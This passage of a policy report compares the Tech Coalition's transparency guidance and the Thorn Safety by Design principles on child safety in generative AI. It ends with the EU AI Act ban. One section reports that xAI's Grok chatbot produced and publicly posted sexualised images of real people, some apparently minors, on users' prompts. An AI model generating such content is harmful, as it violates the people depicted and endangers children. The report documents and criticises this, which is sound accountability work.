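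Even a failure rate may not be enough to compare two companies. One might have asked experts to look for weaknesses in an image model, while the other ran millions of routine prompts through a text model. A higher failure rate at the first company could simply mean that its tests were harder.

The argument is much weaker when the test stays the same. If a company runs identical prompts before and after an update, and the number of harmful outputs falls from 500 to 50, its safeguards have probably improved, at least for those prompts. This is consistent with the paper, which objects to comparing tests that aren't alike. Even a count on its own shows that the safeguards failed at least that many times.

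A company that publishes neither its methods nor its failure rates can dismiss outsiders' criticism of its failure count by saying that the number lacks context, even though only the company has that context. The Tech Coalition does tell readers to treat missing context as a limit on what the results can support. The same limit should apply to low failure counts, since a low count from undisclosed tests is no evidence that a model is safe.

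The coalition worries that critics who focus on totals will discourage companies from testing hard or publishing what they find. The concern is reasonable, because a company that doesn't look for failures won't have any to report. It is also convenient for the coalition, which model developers help to fund. Developers could answer much of the criticism, without revealing their prompts, by publishing the number of attempts, the general kind of test, the severity of the failures and what they changed afterwards. Britain's authorised testers might eventually do even better by running the same tests on several companies' models, if the regulations let them publish the results.

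### What model developers should report

The coalition's Trust framework is a voluntary guide to what companies should publish about their child-safety work. The industry wrote it in 2022 after consulting governments and civil society, and revised it in 2024. An appendix, the Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI*, applied it to model developers in 2026. The appendix keeps the framework's three categories:

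| Category | What a model developer might publish |
|---|---|
| Policies and practices | What uses it prohibits, how the rules have changed, which model updates trigger a new safety evaluation, and which outside groups it works with |
| Processes and systems | How it sources and cleans training data, how it red-teams, what it tries to detect, how the model responds to risky requests, and how it enforces its rules |
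| Outcomes | How much abusive content and how many accounts it acted on, and how many reports it made to the authorities, with separate figures for training data and red teaming |

The separate figures are the most useful addition, because readers who see only the total can get the wrong idea. Suppose a developer makes 10,000 reports in one year: 9,000 about training data, 200 from red teaming and 800 about users. The next year it makes 2,000: 100 about training data, 100 from red teaming and 1,800 about users. The total has fallen by 80%, but reports about users have more than doubled.

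The appendix says all companies should publish the basic numbers for content, accounts and reports. It only encourages them to give separate figures for training data and red teaming, and suggests they might also count rejected prompts and closed conversations.

The appendix also doesn't list the number of red-team attempts or the size of the training dataset among the information to report. A company could follow it closely and report that testing produced 500 harmful outputs, without saying whether that was out of 1,000 attempts or 10 million. The coalition's own paper on red teaming explains why that count would be almost useless without the number of attempts. Adding the number of attempts to the appendix would be an easy improvement.

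The appendix links to reporting pages from Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI. The coalition offers these as examples of robust reporting but doesn't say that they already follow the new advice. Meta's example is its enforcement report for Facebook, which covers what people post there. That suits the original framework, but the report doesn't show what Meta found in its AI training data or how its models performed in tests.

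By September 2025, before the appendix came out, Anthropic had said it was working on red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. A spokesperson told Mithani that in-house experts did the work and continued to assess what the models could do, but the company didn't explain its approach. Under the appendix, a company should describe its testing process and, ideally, give a separate figure for what the testing found, so Anthropic's earlier account would fall well short. Mithani found that few companies talked publicly about such testing, possibly because they feared the legal consequences. If so, a safe harbor might improve disclosure as well as testing.

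### The member survey and the mileposts

In the Tech Coalition's survey for 2025, 49 of the 57 members that responded said they used formal safety-by-design reviews. Fewer said they had a structured way of assessing risk (37), documented their risks of online child sexual exploitation and abuse (33) or used red teaming (25). At least 16 members therefore reported using formal reviews but did not report documenting those risks.

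The 25 companies that red-team are 44% of those that answered, but a company such as a payment firm or web host may have no generative model to test. The survey doesn't show how many of the other 32 build or offer one, so it is unclear whether 44% is low. It also doesn't show how often the 25 companies test, or whether they have ever delayed a release because of what they found.

On transparency, 25 members reported being fully aligned with the Trust framework and 17 reported being partly aligned. These answers concern the general framework, because the appendix for model developers didn't exist until 2026. A company could be fully aligned in 2025 without having published anything about its training data.

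The 317 mileposts from 2025 cover the same wide range of companies. Prevention mileposts rose from 37 to 98, detection from 41 to 117 and response from 44 to 102. The increase came partly from a larger membership, but the average per company also more than doubled, to between five and six. Of the 57 companies, 54 completed at least one, so the increase wasn't due to just a few very active companies.

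The coalition doesn't say how many of the 317 steps concerned generative AI. The total also counts every step equally, regardless of how many children use the product or how much the step reduces the risk to them. A company could complete several steps in a year when its product became more dangerous, and a company that had done the work earlier might complete none.

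## How the work relates to the Thorn and All Tech Is Human principles

The Safety by Design principles are public promises by named companies, whereas most of what the coalition's members do on generative AI happens in private. Thorn began drafting the principles with All Tech Is Human and a group of AI companies in June 2023, and they published them on 23 April 2024. Polgar (2024) announced the first ten signatories in *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which provides an image-generation platform, joined in July 2024.

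Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) credits Amazon's cloud AI business, Civitai, Hugging Face, Inflection, Metaphysic, Stability AI and the outsourcing firm Teleperformance with helping to write the principles. Hugging Face and Inflection did not sign them, and Teleperformance promised only to help its clients meet them. Hugging Face's absence matters because the company hosts other developers' models, and the principles cover hosting as well as training.

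### What the signatories promised

The nine commitments follow a model through development, deployment and maintenance, and Thorn (2024) published them in full.

During development, companies must find CSAM in their training data, remove it and report confirmed cases. They must also address the risk of training image, video or audio models on depictions of children alongside adult sexual content, because a model may combine the two. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, uses software to separate the two kinds of material. It says its detector for sexual content is about 95% accurate, but its tools for estimating age are generally less accurate.

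Developers also promise to test throughout development, as far as the law allows, whether a model can produce abuse material, and to feed the results back into training. The last development commitment concerns provenance, or information about where content came from, which is meant to help investigators tell generated images from photographs even when someone has tried to hide the difference.

Before hosting its own model, a company must assess whether the model can generate abuse material and add safeguards. When it hosts other developers' models, it must keep harmful ones to a minimum. Once a product is running, the company must combat abusive content throughout the system and give users a way to report problems. It should also try to publish a child-safety section in each model's documentation.

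The maintenance commitments include removing nudify services, and models built to produce CSAM, from platforms and search results. Companies also promise to fund research, keep their safeguards effective and fight CSAM of every kind on their services.

Some of the commitments are firm, such as reporting confirmed CSAM found in training data, but others are looser. A company need only "endeavor" to publish information about its models, and it could satisfy part of the provenance commitment by considering a watermark. The principles set no figures for accuracy or testing. The longer paper recommends more detailed measures, but companies could sign up to the principles alone.

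### How the two efforts differ and overlap

| | Safety by Design principles | Tech Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Two nonprofits, with several companies | Member companies and coalition staff, often after outside consultation |
| Who may join | Companies that develop, deploy, maintain or use generative AI | Technology companies that meet nine conditions and pay a fee |
| What companies promise | Nine commitments about their models and services | To prohibit abuse, act on reports and take part in shared work |
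| What the public can see | Who signed, and progress reports from companies that take part | Combined totals, general guidance and whatever each member publishes |
| What follows a breach | Possible bad publicity, but no stated penalty | No stated penalty for a model with weak safeguards |

The coalition is more useful than the principles to a safety team with an urgent problem, because it offers regular contact with other companies, a template for the report the team has to file and, through Lantern, a way to warn others. An outsider who wants to know what a company said it would do will learn more from the principles.

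Seven companies have signed the principles and are also members of the coalition: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Stability AI joined the coalition after taking part in Pathways. Five of the seven have seats on the coalition's board. The other four signatories, Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI, don't appear to be coalition members. NVIDIA is a coalition member but is not on Thorn's list of signatories.

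The coalition's work helps companies put the principles into practice. Google told Thorn that it had led several of the coalition's working groups on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, and that these groups produced the template for reporting AI-generated material to NCMEC. Meta told Thorn that it uses the template, and also said it had begun sharing signals about nudify apps through Lantern. OpenAI said it had joined Lantern too, at least a year before it announced in November 2026 that it was exchanging signals there, so a company may join some time before it takes an active part.

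The Tech Coalition cites the principles in its Trust appendix for model developers as a third-party initiative that a number of its members have committed to. It suggests that companies mention such pledges and their coalition membership in their transparency reports. Google, Meta and OpenAI cite the coalition in their answers to Thorn.

This is reasonable when a company describes something it did, such as leading a working group, but weaker when membership is the only evidence. The Tech Coalition's *Trust* states that companies have demonstrated their commitment to accountability by joining. A developer could cite its coalition membership as evidence that it takes the principles seriously, and vice versa, without anyone having examined its models.

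Companies can also use the principles without signing them. Runway, which makes video-generation models, is not on Thorn's list of signatories, but McDowell (2026) says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that its approach "closely aligns" with the principles. Runway describes its safeguards under the same three stages and says it made 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025. That is more than some signatories have disclosed, although Runway hasn't promised Thorn further updates.

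### What the progress reports show

All the signatories agreed to publish their progress. Thorn recommended reporting every three months, but some companies would agree to report only once a year, according to Thorn (2024). Civitai and Metaphysic were the first to report, in July 2024, and Invoke followed in October.

In the short quarterly reports from October 2024, Civitai said it had made no progress since July because of other priorities, and Metaphysic said it had made none because it was busy raising money. By January 2025, Civitai had started scanning generated images as well as prompts, which closed one of the gaps Thorn had identified (Thorn, 2025). The coalition's combined totals would not have shown that either company had stalled or that Civitai had started again.

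The first annual report covered April 2024 to April 2025 and came out in October 2025. In *Safety by Design*, Portnoff and Simpson (2025) let companies answer a survey or link to their own transparency reports. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI provided only links, Anthropic and Google did both, and the other six answered the survey.

Companies that answered could also choose whether Thorn would compare their actions with their promises. The report contains such comparisons only for the four companies that don't appear to be in the coalition:

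| Company | Measures it reported | Examples of what it had not yet done |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | Screening prompts and outputs, and removing 282 models that could produce abuse material | Assess other developers' models before hosting them, or match uploads against outside lists of known CSAM |
| Invoke | Monitoring prompts and blocking models on a list kept by Thorn | Check uploaded and generated images for CSAM |
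| Metaphysic | Having people review all training data and generated media | Red-team its models consistently for child safety |
| Mistral AI | Filtering nudity from training images and testing new models before release | Check outputs for abuse material, or add a child-safety section to its model documentation |

These four were not necessarily the worst. They let Thorn publish their shortcomings, and there is no equivalent list for the seven larger or better-known companies, so none of the companies in both efforts received Thorn's most useful form of scrutiny.

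The larger companies disclosed some useful facts. Google said it had found CSAM while preparing training datasets in 2025 and had reported it to NCMEC. Anthropic said it had detected and reported 859 pieces of CSAM uploaded by users, but it was still setting up hash matching for its training data a year after signing the principles. OpenAI gave a single sentence about training data, in which it said it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content and reduces its processing of personal data.

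Google also said it had written more than 19,000 test prompts and evaluated more than 700,000 model responses in 2024. It didn't say how many of the responses were harmful, so the figures measure how much testing it did but not how well its models performed.

Civitai's figures are the most detailed. It detected 338,292 prompts that broke its rules on child exploitation and confirmed 191 cases of AI-generated CSAM among the outputs. The low number of confirmed cases is encouraging, but Civitai says its output detectors are only 75% to 80% accurate, so they may have missed some.

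Mistral AI reported that it had audited 100% of its datasets for CSAM and other exploitative material. Portnoff and Simpson point out that this figure refers to a general filter for sexual content. Such filters can miss exploitative images that contain no nudity, as well as CSAM that looks different from commercial pornography. Mistral had also not confirmed what safeguards its image generation supplier, Black Forest Labs, had in place. A company that buys a model from a supplier can sign the principles without controlling how the model was trained.

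Thorn did not check any of the companies' answers. It also supplies detection tools to some of the companies it reports on, including OpenAI, which gives it expertise but also a commercial relationship with them. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) is nonetheless fairly blunt about the industry as a whole. It reports almost no use of provenance measures in openly released models and no meaningful safeguards against people using AI agents or coding tools to automate sextortion or build nudify services.

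Reporting seems to have slowed since then. Thorn now says the annual reports cover companies "who choose to participate", which is looser than the original promise. In late August 2026 its progress page still linked to the first annual report, and Thorn's *2026 mid-year update* (2026) didn't mention the principles. A second report on the same timetable would have been due in October 2026, but none appears to have come out.

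Thorn has put some of its effort into formal standards instead. It led the creation of a working group at the IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standards, to turn Safety by Design into a recommended practice. The group voted in September 2025 to send its draft to a ballot. Thorn hopes such standards will make third-party audits possible, which would fix the biggest weakness of its own reports.

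### The Grok scandal

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late 2025 users began asking it to turn photographs of real people, mostly women, into sexualised images, and it posted the results in public.

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives the best measurement of what Grok was producing. The research group collected 20,000 Grok images between 25 December and 1 January without filtering by content. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of them, and people who looked under 18 appeared in 2%, or about 400 images. Some looked younger than five. The 2% covers every image of someone who looked like a minor, and apparent age is an estimate, so it is not a count of CSAM.

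On 23 January 2026, 35 US attorneys general demanded that xAI do more to stop Grok from generating non-consensual intimate images and CSAM. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) said users had repeatedly prompted Grok to "undress" women and children. California's attorney general was already investigating whether the images broke state law. These are prosecutors' allegations, not court findings.

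X first put the responsibility on users, saying on 3 January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. The attorneys general made their demands nine days later, so they evidently didn't think this was enough. In a letter to US Senator Chuck Grassley, xAI said it was investing in better detection, monitoring public interactions with Grok and adding more information to its NCMEC reports.

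Neither X nor xAI is among the eleven signatories, so Grok is an example of what happens when companies have not committed to the principles, rather than of a signatory breaking them. The principles call for companies to assess a model before hosting it and to guard against abusive outputs. X introduced its new limits within weeks of the outcry, which suggests that xAI could have put at least some of them in place from the start.

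X's position in the coalition is harder to establish. Its chief executive told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that the company was applying to join Lantern, but that doesn't show it was admitted. It is also unclear whether any membership X held would cover Grok. Membership might have made little difference, because the conditions include no standard for a model's safeguards. Lantern would not have helped much either, since the platform's own tool was making the images.

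Lawsuits followed, and the plaintiffs in one later added Stability AI, which is part of both efforts, as a defendant. Their claims are allegations too, and being sued doesn't show that a company broke its promises. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to banning AI-generated CSAM from its platforms, reporting it and keeping its safeguards effective. Thorn's annual report doesn't help much in judging whether the company has done so, because Stability AI only linked to its own account. Unlike Thorn or the coalition, a court can order a company to hand over test results and records of its training data.

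### What the EU ban adds

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, now bans some of these systems. The ban covers AI nudification apps and AI-generated CSAM, and took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. EU lawmakers added it through an amendment that came into force in July and also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

The ban requires companies to keep prohibited systems out of the EU, whether or not they have signed a pledge or joined an alliance. A company that ignored the principles would risk some embarrassment, but the AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for supplying a prohibited system. The ban matters most for nudify services, because their operators have little reason to join a child-safety group and no good reputation to protect.

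Regulators will still have to decide which systems fall under the ban, which Invoke's experience suggests may be difficult. Invoke told Thorn that it couldn't reliably distinguish models built to undress people from those merely capable of it, because it often lacked context such as how a model's provider advertised it. An app that advertises fake nudes is easy to classify, but a general image model with poor safeguards is harder. The testing that both voluntary efforts recommend could provide much of the evidence for such models.
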